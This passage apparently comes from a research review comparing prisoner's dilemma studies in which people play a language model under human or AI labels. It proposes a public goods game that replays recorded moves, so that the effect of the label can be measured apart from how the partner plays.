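*When Trust Collides* (2025) and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) both use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each gains by defecting whatever the other does. *When Trust Collides* varies the label while the partner is always a language model, so it can isolate the label's effect. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2. Letting them chat with it before the first round raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. With chat before every round, people cooperated with the AI no less than with another person, but they tended to return a human partner's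 cooperation or defection and to cooperate with the AI regardless. GPT-5.2 started by cooperating and rarely defected first. Because the label was true, people could have been responding to the way it played or to the word "AI".

None of the four studies includes all four combinations of real and announced partner. An experiment that tested all four with an AI agent making the decisions could use the public goods game, since contributions are numbers and have no prose style. It would measure the effect of the label separately from the agent's response to how humans and machines play.

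Even then, the partner's true nature could influence the agent only through the partner's moves. In the first round the agent has seen no moves, so any difference in its contribution must come from the label. In later rounds, the effects of label and behavior are hard to separate, because a partner that receives little will probably give little back. The experimenter could prevent this by recording the moves of real people and models in advance and replaying them under both labels. A recording can't respond to the agent, so the game would be less like a real partnership, but every agent would face the same moves.
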